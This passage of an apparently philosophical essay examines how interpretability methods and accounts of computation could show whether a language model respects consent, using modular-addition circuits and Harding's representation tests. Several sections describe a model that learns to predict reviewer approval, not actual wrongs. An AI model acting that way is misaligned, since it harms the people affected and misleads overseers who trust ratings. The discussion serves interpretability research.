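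The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, first finding parts of the network that could do the task alone and then interpreting them. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 possible interpretations each. When they repeated the experiments with hidden layers of two to five units, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but the number stopped falling at about four tasks.

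The two procedures for "exclusive or" differ much as the constraint and two-licence procedures do. A network could therefore pass every test for both, even when researchers look only at groups of units. Whether that matters depends on the purpose. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* allows that two explanations may be equally useful if they always predict the same behaviour. But someone who wants to know whether a fault would make the network too permissive or too cautious needs to know which of the two moral procedures it runs.

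### Simplicity

When several explanations fit a network, the simplest may be a good guess about what it has learned. The Pythia results give some support to this, because simpler maps succeeded as the model learned the task. Geiger and colleagues add that people and neural networks tend to learn compact solutions, and that some networks first memorise answers and later replace them with a general method.

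It is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. If a linear map scores 90% and a non-linear map with two layers scores 97%, the definition of implementation gives us no basis for choosing between them. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers argued about the same trade-off for probes and never settled it. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in the tiny networks either, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* asks why we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one extra component.

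Choosing the simpler of two moral procedures may give the wrong answer. Reacting to the word "secretly" is simpler than working out who agreed to what, so if both procedures fitted a set of tests equally well, a preference for simplicity would select the one that ignores consent, whichever the network ran. Simplicity is more useful for comparing maps. If a procedure needs a much simpler map in a trained network than in an untrained one, training has probably produced some of the structure that the map captures.

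### Equal amounts of information

Kersten (2026) reviews *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), in which Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini try to solve the problem with a condition about information. Their robust mapping account has three conditions. First, physical states must map to computational states, and the laws governing the system must generate the steps of the computation. Second, every step of the computation must correspond to a lawful physical change. The third and crucial condition is that the physical states carry the same amount of information as the computational states they map to. A description is weak if it meets only the first two conditions and robust if it meets all three. A robust description is strong if someone can also use the system to compute, as with an ordinary digital computer.

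Kersten reports that Anderson and Piccinini use the information condition against one argument that every physical system performs every computation. The argument relies on a construction with finite-state automata, which they say yields only a weak description.

The condition seems to exclude the map in the photograph example too. If all eight cases are equally common, the first coordinate of (*k*, *k*) carries 3 bits of information, because it identifies one case out of eight. W is 1 in a quarter of the cases and carries about 0.81 bits. The lookup table also fails, since its marks for H and C together carry 2 bits. This is an advantage over the causal account, which allowed the table.

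But to apply the condition to a trained network, we have to decide what counts as a state. Activations vary continuously and almost always carry incidental details, such as the wording of the question. If every difference counts, hardly any network implements anything. Even a computer chip would fail, because its voltages vary slightly. We could group activations as engineers group voltages, but then we could also group the eight values of the first coordinate into two, which would give it exactly as much information as W. We can therefore apply the condition only once we know which groupings are legitimate, which is close to the question the condition was meant to answer. Kersten notes that the book contains little about modelling in cognitive science and neuroscience, where nobody has designed the system and specified its groupings in advance.

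### Predicting what happens on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues judge a mapping mainly by how well it predicts. Suppose a child can say whether two shapes have the same relation to each other as two faces do, and we think she compares each pair and then compares the results. If we are right, she should be able to do the task with arrows instead of faces, because she already knows up from down and only needs to apply the same comparison to the arrows. If she fails, she learned something narrower than we thought. A mapping that relies on features the system doesn't use is unlikely to predict such a result.

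Sutter and colleagues have evidence that this test works. In their main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When they tested only with names that were not in the training sentences, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well. Evidence from Huang and colleagues that causal states predict a model's success on unfamiliar questions also supports the test.

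In the first version of the experiment, an untrained model scored perfectly on sentences that the map had never seen, so new wording alone was too easy a test. The new cases have to differ in some way that a map could not have learned from the old ones.

This matters most when two features always occur together. Suppose that in every test case, a text contains the word "secretly" exactly when someone has refused consent. A network sets an inner unit to 1 if the word is present and to 0 otherwise, and it objects when the unit is 1. A researcher proposes a procedure in which refusal sets an inner variable, which causes the objection, and maps that variable to the unit. The unit has the predicted value in every test case, and setting it to 0 or 1 changes the answer as predicted. The mapping therefore passes every test if the researcher intervenes only on inner variables, even though the network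 bases its decision on the word and not on refusal.

One response is to restrict the claim to cases where secrecy and refusal coincide. The claim then makes no false predictions, but it is still wrong about the cause. A better response is to add cases where one occurs without the other, such as the surprise party.

Such testing can't completely settle whether a network implements a procedure, because a network could follow the procedure on any finite set of cases and depart from it on the next. A failure on new cases can also be hard to interpret, since a network may run the procedure on familiar inputs and do something else on unfamiliar ones. A claim that a network implements a procedure should therefore state which cases it covers. For example, a network that works out consent for photographs and diaries, but not for medical treatment, implements the procedure within a limited domain.

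### Comparing networks without interpreting them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid part of the problem by testing whether two networks run the same procedure without specifying the procedure. They produce variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. If two networks run the same procedure, each should be no closer to its own variants than to the other's. The score is 1 if this measure never distinguishes the two groups of variants and 0 if it always does.

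To check the method, the researchers wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted its members. The researchers built 100 small transformers for each procedure, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same procedure had high scores with each other. Networks with different sorting procedures had an average score of 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting networks, so the method also detected that some procedures were more alike than others.

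The researchers then compared Pythia models with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on the task with Juana and Kristi. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agreed with earlier work that found different mechanisms in the two families, although a few pairs of models from different families were unexpectedly similar.

In principle, researchers could build small networks that run the constraint and two-licence procedures and see which one a trained network resembles. But this method still has to restrict the maps, since it measures similarity with linear maps and would miss a likeness that only a non-linear map could reveal. It also requires researchers to know which components they can alter safely. A high score shows only that two networks are alike, and two networks that both react to the word "secretly" would also score highly.

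### Controls for a claim about consent

Suppose a company reports that its language model runs the constraint procedure, because an alignment map has reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 95%. That score should first be compared with the score of an equally large map, trained in the same way, on a copy of the model with random weights. If the second score is 93%, the map probably accounts for most of the reported accuracy, rather than anything the model learned. The comparison should include a separate score for the replacements that ought to change the answer.

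The company should also report results for a series of maps, starting with groups of units, then linear maps, then increasingly large non-linear ones. A single result for the best map doesn't show how much of the success is due to the map. If only a very large map finds W, and it does so equally well at every stage of training, we have little reason to think that the model learned to compute W.

Researchers should test the map on different kinds of cases from those used to fit it. If they fit it to cases about photographs, they could test it on cases about private messages, borrowed belongings and medical treatment. To separate features that usually occur together, they should include cases where someone consents to a harm and cases where an act is kept secret but nobody has refused it. They should also check that the replacements leave the model in states that ordinary questions produce.

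Finally, the researchers should test rival procedures using maps of the same size and the same amount of data as for the constraint procedure. The rivals should include the two-licence procedure, the approval predictor and a procedure that reacts to secrecy. If the approval predictor does as well as the constraint procedure, the company has not shown that its model respects consent. If only the two-licence procedure does as well, the company can still say that the model takes harm and consent into account, but not whether a wrong blocks the act or a licence permits it.

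## Mechanistic accounts: parts, functions and malfunction

If a network's interchange intervention accuracy is 95%, it departs from the constraint procedure in 5% of cases. On a causal account, the network is strictly running a different procedure, one that includes those departures. An engineer might instead say that it runs the constraint procedure but sometimes executes it incorrectly. Mechanistic accounts allow the engineer's description because they treat computing as a function that a system's parts can fail to perform.

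### Parts with a job to do

Piccinini's *Computing Mechanisms* (2007) defines a mechanism as a set of parts whose functions and organisation explain what the whole can do. A computing mechanism's function is to produce outputs from inputs, and possibly from its internal states, according to a general rule. The rule must cover every input of the relevant kind, and the output must depend on the input. The states need not represent anything. A sorting machine can sort correctly or incorrectly even if the items on its list stand for nothing.

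This gives Piccinini an answer to Putnam, who could group a rock's states however he liked. In a computer chip, the parts limit how its states can be grouped. Memory cells settle only near certain voltages, and other parts respond the same way to every voltage near the same value. A cell passes through other voltages when it changes state, but the chip's timing keeps these from affecting anything else.

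The rule must also be independent of the material. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may refer only to differences between states that many materials could provide, so mechanical, magnetic and electronic devices can all perform the same computation. A rock in the sun doesn't compute, because it has no parts organised to perform functions. A stomach has such parts, but Piccinini argues that digestion depends on the chemistry of food and is mostly unaffected by the order in which it arrives. A truly random number generator doesn't compute either, because it produces digits without following any rule. A computer can simulate all three, but a system need not perform a computation that describes it.

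The account also gives a reason to deny that the lookup table runs the constraint procedure. Piccinini regards lookup tables as borderline cases of computing. Even if the table computes its answers, its parts only store the facts and fetch the matching entry, and none of them has the function of producing W from H and C.

A system miscomputes when it is computing a function but its output differs from that function's correct value for the input. Piccinini lists several causes, including broken components, design mistakes, programming errors, rounding and a lack of memory. Suppose a device shows the photograph in case (1, 1, 0) because the part for W has failed. On a causal account, the device has computed a different function, whereas on the mechanistic account it was running the constraint procedure and miscomputed, provided that the part's function is to produce W.

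Piccinini stays neutral about what gives a part its function and leaves biologists and engineers to identify functions in practice. But people grow neural networks rather than build them, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi put it, so engineers do not assign functions to the parts of a trained network.

### Circles that add

The classic example of a mechanism found in a trained network comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

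The network had learned to place numbers on circles, which turns addition into rotation. On a clock face, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is the position of 2. The network used five main circles. On a circle with frequency *k*, moving from one number to the next takes *k*/113 of a full turn, and the five frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The network's score for a possible answer *c* to *a* + *b* was roughly a weighted sum of five terms of the form

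cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

Every term equals 1 when *c* is correct. A single circle barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of a full turn of 113. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer about 1.4.

The parts of this mechanism are groups of neurons. Of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer, 433 mostly followed a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced these neurons' activations with values calculated from a formula, accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the network's error, while keeping only the five reduced it by 70%. The researchers also found ten directions in the middle layer's activations, two for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved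 the error, and removing them made the network worse than random guessing.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that not all networks add this way. They called adding angles the Clock, and described another procedure, the Pizza, in networks without ordinary attention. The Pizza averages the positions of the two numbers, which usually gives a point inside the circle. On a clock face, the average of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre, so the network can work out the sum from that line.

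This fails for numbers opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7, and 2 and 8, both average to the centre, although their sums differ. Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, which has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still caused errors. When they kept only one circle of a Pizza network, it answered 32.8% of pairs correctly. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle need not be nearly opposite on another.

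Later work kept the circles but revised much of the rest of the account. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out that earlier studies had shown what a network's middle layer produced but not how. They found that each neuron in a Pizza network contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle, and that these areas add up to approximately the area under a curve, which gives the wave the network needs.

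*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes an abstract procedure that covers both the Clock and the Pizza and resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each group of neurons in the networks similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, though less sharply, and the right answer is the one that fits all the groups.

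Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, along with hundreds of new ones. They found that the supposed Clock network averaged positions just as the Pizza network did, and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric approach in a very different kind of network, an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

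Researchers identified the main parts correctly in 2023 but were still revising their account of how the parts work together more than two years later, even though the task had a known right answer and the network was small enough to test on every input. A claim about how a language model combines harm and consent deserves at least as much caution.

### What gives a part its function

We could appeal to history to justify saying that the neurons with frequency 42 have the function of helping the network add. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in the 1970s that a part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there. Hearts exist because they pump blood, so pumping is their function, and the noise they make is a by-product.

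Training provides a history of this kind. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. Once the circles worked, weight decay removed the memorised answers. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports Varma and others' explanation that the general method replaces memorisation because it produces stronger outputs from weights of the same total size. The circles therefore survived because they added numbers accurately and needed smaller weights than memorisation did.

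But some features of a network arise by chance. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, showed that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that the random starting weights determine which one dominates. Training may explain why a neuron carries some useful frequency, but not why it carries frequency 42 rather than 41.

Another answer, which Robert Cummins defended in 1975, is that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system, regardless of the part's history. This suits interpretability research, because researchers can test fairly directly what a part contributes by deleting it.

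The historical view and Cummins's view can disagree about a part that has lost its role. Zhong and colleagues found extra circles in their Pizza network that seemed suited to handle the nearly opposite pairs. They suspected that these circles had formed early in training and that weight decay had later made them unimportant. On the historical view, the circles might still have the function of correcting errors, as a blind eye still has the function of seeing. On Cummins's view, they have that function only if they still help correct errors. They may still have helped, since Yip and colleagues found that a Pizza network uses waves of twice the main frequencies to make up for nearly opposite pairs.

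A different weakness of the contribution view is that a part can contribute to many capacities. Piccinini notes that a heart's noises contribute to a doctor's ability to diagnose. He thinks there is an objective answer about a part's function once we fix what we want to explain. But one inner state of a network may contribute both to its capacity to avoid wronging people and to its capacity to please reviewers, and which capacity we choose to explain affects what counts as a malfunction.

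Designers' intentions settle the choice for a pocket calculator, because its designers decided what each circuit was for. The developers of a language model usually have intentions only about its behaviour. If a company wants its model to respect consent, a model whose answers fail to do so is defective as a product. But the company's wish does not make working out consent the function of any particular group of neurons, and there may be no group that does this.

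### When training rewards approval

The historical view raises a problem when training strengthens whatever earns high ratings from human reviewers. Suppose a network has a part that tracks W, whether showing the photograph would wrong the friend. Training kept this part because it helped the network's answers get high ratings, so its function might seem to be raising ratings, whatever it tracks.

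That would reverse what counts as an error. Suppose the friend hides embarrassment so well that the reviewer sees nothing wrong. The part correctly detects a wrong, and the network withholds the photograph. If the part's function is to secure approval, it has malfunctioned, because the reviewer would have preferred the other answer, and a network that gave that answer and embarrassed the friend would be working properly.

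A defender of the historical view can reply that evolution kept hearts because they helped animals survive and reproduce, yet we say the heart's function is to pump blood, since that is how it helped. Likewise, if the part earned approval by working out whether someone would be wronged, then working that out is its function.

This is a good reply as long as the reviewers judge well. But suppose they misjudge 20 of 1,000 training cases. A network that tracks W perfectly will disagree with them in those 20 cases, while one that tracks their disapproval, R, never will. Training therefore favours R, unless R is harder to learn. If the reviewers make no mistakes in training, tracking W and tracking R earn the same ratings, so the history of rewards cannot show which of them the part has the function of tracking. New cases where W and R differ can show which one the part tracks, but a researcher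 would need to know which cases the reviewers saw and how they rated them to claim on historical grounds that this is also the part's function.

Language models complicate the history further, because they learn to predict text before anyone rates their answers. A part might have formed because it helped predict what people write about consent, and later training might have put it to a new use. Feathers probably have a similar history, since they seem to have kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly.

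### A mistake or a different procedure

If a network shows a photograph that embarrasses a friend who refused permission, we can't tell from that output alone whether it made an error in running the constraint procedure or correctly ran a different one.

The addition network shows how evidence from inside a network can help distinguish a mistake in addition from a failure to add at all. For roughly the first 1,400 passes through its training data, Nanda and colleagues' network only memorised answers, and the five frequencies played no part in its success. From then until about 9,400 passes, it still did badly on unseen pairs, but it did increasingly well when the researchers kept only the five frequencies in its output. The network was therefore developing a means of adding while the memorised material interfered with it. A wrong answer late in this period is plausibly a mistake in addition,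 but a wrong answer after 1,000 passes is not, because nothing in the network was adding yet.

Wittgenstein's puzzle about the pupil who adds 2 suggests that such evidence may never be enough. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke gives a version in which someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 plus 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant "quus", where *x* quus *y* is the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and is 5 otherwise. In that case, the right answer would have been 5. All the person's earlier answers fit both rules, so the sceptic asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus.

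A network raises the same puzzle. Suppose its training covered photographs, diaries and private messages, but not genetic tests. "Respect consent" and "respect consent except in cases never trained on" require the same answer in every training case. If the network recommends publishing a relative's DNA results against her wishes, it has either broken the first rule or followed the second.

Kripke argues that dispositions, meaning what someone would do in cases that have not yet come up, can't settle which rule they follow. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so what someone would answer can differ from what they should answer given the rule they mean. For addition modulo 113, researchers can test a network's dispositions by running all 12,769 pairs, although nobody can run a language model on every possible text. But if we took the rule from the network's dispositions alone, the network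 would be following the rule with the exception, and no network could ever make a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same defect in causal accounts.

A function supplies a standard that a network can fail to meet. But if the function comes from training, it doesn't settle which of the two rules is the standard, because both would have earned the same rewards. The network's parts are more informative. When the addition network had only memorised its training pairs, it stored answers for those pairs and no others. The final network used the same five circles for trained and untrained pairs, so it had no separate machinery for the trained ones.

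A researcher could look for a similar difference in the DNA case. If the part for W registers a wrong, as it does for photographs, and the network recommends publication only because a later step fails, there is a strong case for calling the recommendation an error. If the part doesn't respond to DNA cases at all, the network may be running a procedure that covers fewer topics. The network would not need a part that detects unfamiliar cases, just as a calculator with an eight-digit display needs no rule about longer numbers. Whether the limit counts as a failure depends on what the device is for.

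Simplicity also seems to favour the rule without the exception. Kripke replies that we can use simplicity to choose between two hypotheses, but not to learn what fact would make either of them true. In a network, however, a kind of simplicity can be a cause of what the network learns. Nanda and colleagues' networks learned to add only when trained with weight decay or some similar pressure towards simpler solutions. This pressure helps explain why training might produce a general rule instead of a list of answers, but it doesn't ensure that the rule is the one we wanted.

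A network's dispositions and parts can reveal a great deal about what it will do and how, but they do not determine what it ought to do. Someone who calls an answer a miscomputation therefore has to say what function the network or its part has, and why that function applies to the case in question.

### How small errors add up

Even a network with the right parts will not carry out every step perfectly. To run the constraint procedure on a written description, a language model has to find B, H and C in the text, work out W and then decide. Suppose each of these five steps goes right 98% of the time, and that errors at different steps are independent. The chance that all five go right is

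0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904,

so almost one run in ten contains an error. In a procedure with 50 such steps, only about 36% of runs would be free of errors. Some errors don't affect the answer. If the friend consents, for example, a mistake about whether the photograph is embarrassing makes no difference. The network could thus give the right answer more often than it carries out the procedure correctly, and accuracy would overstate how well it does so.

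Networks can reduce such errors by doing the same work several times. He et al. studied networks with 512 neurons that added numbers modulo 23. Each neuron gave a noisy signal, but the noise largely cancelled out across neurons that shared a frequency, much as in a majority vote. If the constraint procedure ran three copies of each step and took the majority answer, each step would be right about 99.9% of the time, and all five would be right about 99.4% of the time. These figures assume that the copies fail independently. Voting would not help if all three classified a sarcastic "go ahead, ruin my life" as consent.

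The pattern of errors matters as much as their number. A network that follows the constraint procedure in 98% of cases might make its mistakes at random, but if they all involve a friend who hides embarrassment, the network looks much more like an approval predictor. A single Pizza circle also fails in a regular way, even when all its parts work perfectly, because averaging the positions of opposite numbers loses information.

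Someone who claims that a network approximately implements a procedure should therefore report which cases go wrong and how far off the intermediate results are. Yip and colleagues did something like this for addition. They used the network's weights to bound the error in the areas its neurons approximate, without running the network on every pair of numbers.

### Whether a distributed network has parts

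The mechanistic account may seem unsuited to neural networks, which tend to spread information across many overlapping units. Piccinini himself held in 2007 that typical neural networks compute but are "computationally primitive", like a single logic gate, because their units have functions but their computations do not break down into simpler ones by those units. A network like that could give good answers about consent without having any part that computes W. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who are optimistic about interpretability, accept that some models may have memorised certain answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

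Piccinini's description does not fit the addition networks. Their parts are groups of neurons and directions in the activations, which are easy to miss when looking at neurons one at a time.

A network can also appear to have no parts because researchers have described it in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that networks that multiply modulo a prime number do so by converting multiplication into addition, and that their neurons fall into clear groups under a form of Fourier analysis suited to multiplication. Researchers had been using a form suited to addition, which made the networks seem to use every frequency and suggested a messier procedure than the one for addition.

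Multiplication modulo 7 shows how this works. When divided by 7, the powers of 3 from 3¹ to 3⁶ leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, the network can replace them with their exponents, 2 and 3, and add these to get 5. The remainder for 3⁵ is 5, the same as for 2 × 6 = 12. The new description is less suspect than a flexible alignment map because the researchers took it from the mathematics of multiplication and did not fit it to the results they hoped to find.

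Nobody has a comparable mathematics of consent to guide the search for parts, so a failed search would be hard to interpret. If better searches kept failing, a supporter of the mechanistic account should conclude that the network probably doesn't run the constraint procedure, however good its answers are.

### The evidence a mechanistic claim needs

To support the claim that a language model runs the constraint procedure, a researcher has to find the parts that produce B, H, C and W and show that they are connected in the right way. The part for W should receive its information from the parts for H and C and pass its result on to the decision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate results closely match the network's own at each stage.

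The researcher should also test whether the parts are necessary and sufficient. If the part for W is necessary, removing it should make the model start to show embarrassing photographs of friends who refused, but leave its decisions about harmless photographs unchanged. If the proposed parts are sufficient, the model should still decide correctly with only those parts in place. A part whose removal changes little may still contribute in normal operation, because when researchers delete a layer of a language model, later layers sometimes make up for much of the loss.

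A claim about a part's function needs its own support. A researcher who bases the claim on training should examine the training cases and their ratings, and one who bases it on the part's contribution should name the capacity the part contributes to. A company that appeals to its intentions should have written them down before it saw how the model behaved.

Finally, the standard of error has to be independent of the model's output. Before testing the model, the researcher should specify which cases the procedure covers and have people who have not seen the model's answers record who is harmed and who has consented. If the model then shows a photograph it should have withheld, the researcher can check whether it misread the friend's refusal, computed W incorrectly or did not use W in its decision. Without a standard fixed in advance, the researcher could dismiss any answer that doesn't fit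 the procedure as a malfunction. An approval predictor could then be mistaken for a constraint procedure that malfunctions whenever the reviewers are wrong.

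## Semantic accounts: what makes an inner state about harm or consent

The constraint procedure's inner variable stands for a wrong to someone, while the approval predictor's stands for a reviewer's objection, and this is the only difference between them. Causal and mechanistic accounts describe how such a variable works, but semantic accounts hold that a system computes only if its states stand for something.

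### No computation without representation

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this view its slogan, "no computation without representation", in the 1970s. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, presents it as a way to tell an adding machine, which processes representations, from the solar system, which merely moves as equations describe. Fodor distinguished one computation from another by the form of their symbols, not their content, much as a grammarian can classify sentences without asking what they are about.

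Shagrir gives content a larger role. Suppose a device with two input wires outputs a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low voltage if both are low, and a medium voltage otherwise. If we group low with medium as 0 and treat high as 1, the device implements "and". If we treat low as 0 and group medium with high as 1, it implements "or". Because the same voltages implement both functions at once, Shagrir argues that something further must determine which one the device computes, and he thinks this is content. The device computes "and", for example, if low and medium both stand for zero and high stands for one.

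A network could contain a similar unit. Suppose its activation is low for a harmless photograph, medium for one that harms a friend who consents, and high for one that harms a friend who does not. Grouping low with medium makes it a unit for W, while grouping medium with high makes it a unit for H. Piccinini agrees with Shagrir that something outside such a device settles the grouping, but he denies that this outside factor has to be content. He seems to be right about this unit, because if the rest of the network treats low and medium alike, we have a reason to group them before we decide what the unit represents.

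Shagrir accepts that many changes of content leave a computation unchanged. Suppose a system's low and medium outputs stand for green and its high outputs for red. If they stood for apples and oranges instead, the outputs would still fall into the same two groups. Replacing "this wrongs someone" with "a reviewer would object" is the same kind of change, so on his view the constraint procedure and the approval predictor perform the same computation about different things. He contrasts this with Tyler Burge's view that every change in content changes the computation.

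According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Egan holds that only mathematical content identifies a computational state, which excludes moral content. The states for W and R would then have the same content, a function that gives 1 for the pair (1, 0) and 0 for every other pair. The encyclopedia counts Egan among those who regard other kinds of content as useful for explanation and prediction, not as real properties of the states.

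Piccinini and other critics reject even the minimal claim that computing requires representation. According to the encyclopedia, computability theory and computer science do not seem to presuppose it. Piccinini adds that we may need a way to identify computations without referring to their content before we can say which representations matter to them. Shagrir considers a well-known counterexample, an old vending machine that takes 5- and 10-cent coins and releases a Coke when it has received enough. The machine follows the steps of an abstract automaton, although nothing in it appears to represent anything. Shagrir replies that it implements the automaton but does not compute.

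Whichever view of vending machines is right, a network can implement a value-respecting procedure only if some of its inner states have content. By definition, such a procedure works out a morally relevant consideration, such as whether someone was wronged, and a state that represents nothing could not be the result.

### A wrong that no reviewer would notice

Suppose a friend tells a host, in a long and cheerful exchange of messages, that he may show the guests her beach photograph. Many messages later, she adds that her hospital photograph is private. The host gives a language model the whole exchange and asks whether to show the hospital photograph, which would amuse the guests and embarrass the friend. A reviewer who stopped reading after she gave permission for the beach photograph would not object if the model recommended showing the hospital one.

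Let A be 1 if the friend appears, to a hurried reviewer, to have consented. We can then write the two procedures side by side:

| Procedure | Inner variable | Rule | Value in this case | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | W = H and not C | act if B and not W | W = 1 | withhold |
| Approval | R = H and not A | act if B and not R | R = 0 | show |

The procedures give different results because C is 0 and A is 1. The case is a fair test because the refusal is in the text. If the friend had hidden her embarrassment from everyone and the text showed no sign of it, even a network running the constraint procedure would have no evidence of the wrong.

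Setting the inner variable to 0 or 1 has the same effect in both procedures, so to tell them apart, researchers have to observe its value when W and R differ. But a single observation is ambiguous, because a 0 could represent R correctly or W mistakenly.

Testing a larger set of cases can help. If researchers wrote 100 varied cases of this kind and the state was 0 in 94 of them, it would be implausible to say that the state represents wrongs but is wrong almost whenever reviewers are. If it was 0 in only six, it would be reasonable to call those six errors about W. Researchers could also check whether the network had registered the later message. If it had, and the state was still 0, a missed refusal would not explain the result.

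### Harding's three conditions

Explanations of language networks often assume that the networks represent properties of their inputs. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for testing this assumption. A pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding takes these conditions from widely shared ideas in philosophy and calls them building blocks for a theory, not a complete definition.

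A probe tests for information. The information that activations *h* carry about W is

*I*(W; *h*) = *U*(W) − *U*(W | *h*),

where *U*(W) is the uncertainty about W in bits and *U*(W | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. A probe's average error on new inputs, also in bits, cannot be smaller than the remaining uncertainty. For the eight photograph cases *U*(W) is about 0.81, so a probe with an average error of 0.2 would show that the activations carry at least 0.61 bits about W. This is a weak condition. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that smoke carries information about fire, and tree rings about a tree's age, without any system that represents either.

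To test for use, Harding proposes an "ablate" intervention, which makes the information about W harder to read while leaving information about other properties unchanged. Nobody knows exactly how later layers read W, so researchers train several plausible probes and check that the intervention makes all of them less certain. The network's answers should then get worse in the expected way. If a network choosing between "is" and "are" loses the information about whether the subject is singular, its probabilities should move from 99% and 1% towards 50% each. A switch from "is" to "was" would suggest that the intervention had damaged something else.

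In the photograph example, a network that has lost W should become unsure whether to show photographs that bring a benefit. It should still withhold photographs that bring none, because W doesn't affect that decision. If it starts to recommend them, the intervention has probably disturbed B.

A "correct" intervention tests whether misrepresentation caused an error. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language network, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, moving the relevant state towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. If a model recommends showing the hospital photograph because it misrepresents W, moving the state from W = 0 to W = 1 should make it recommend withholding the photograph. If the answer stays the same, the error has another source, perhaps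 the step that combines W with the benefit.

An interchange intervention cannot always replace this test, because copying a state from another input corrects W only if the network represented W correctly on that input. Harding points out that nothing about the inputs guarantees this.

Philosophers disagree about the third condition, that a representation can be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps the information and use conditions but drops this one, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success in a particular domain. For example, a state that often registered wrongs where there were none might still prevent nearly all the real ones. The condition seems worth keeping for claims about values, because without it we could not say that a network that respects consent had misread a refusal.

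A state that represents R can pass all three tests for W. If wrongs and objections usually coincide, the state carries plenty of information about W. The network uses the state, and ablating it makes the answers worse. In the hospital case, changing it from 0 to 1 corrects the answer. The tests distinguish W from R only if researchers also meet Harding's control condition, which requires an intervention on one property to leave probes for the others almost unchanged. They would have to alter W without altering R, using cases where the two differ.

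Harding accepts that this may be impossible if two properties were correlated throughout training. There may then be no fact about which one the network represents.

### Content that passes from inputs to inner states

Geiger and colleagues, including Harding, apply the three conditions to the variables of a causal model. In the task with two pairs, suppose the second pair consists of faces and E₂ is 1 if they have the same expression. E₂ carries information about whether the expressions match, and the procedure uses it to reach the answer. If both faces are smiling and someone sets E₂ to 0, E₂ misrepresents their expressions as different. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the part of a network that plays E₂'s role inherits its content, so two units in their small network together represent sameness of expression.

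This explains the content of intermediate states, but Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have content. By the same reasoning, a state that combines a state for harm with a state for consent represents harm without consent. If it uses a state for apparent consent instead, it represents something closer to R. The difference between W and R depends on what the earlier states represent.

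Misrepresentation also requires preferring the simpler procedure to one that includes the network's exceptions, because under the second procedure those exceptions wouldn't be mistakes. Geiger and colleagues think this preference may be justified if the larger system treats the deviation from the simpler procedure as a mistake and tends to correct it.

### Where the content of a text-trained model could come from

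A language model trained only on text has never seen an embarrassed face. Philosophers have proposed several sources for the content of its states, and these have different implications for W and R.

On one account, what a state is about depends on the role it plays among other states. In the simplified procedures W and R have the same role, but a language model connects its states to far more than one decision. A state about wronging someone should make the model more likely to conclude that the host owes the friend an apology, even if nobody finds out. A state about objections should matter more when the question is whether the host can expect a complaint. Role may therefore distinguish these two states in a large model. Harding reports a doubt about whether role alone can connect a state to things outside the model, and some philosophers add a causal theory of reference to do this.

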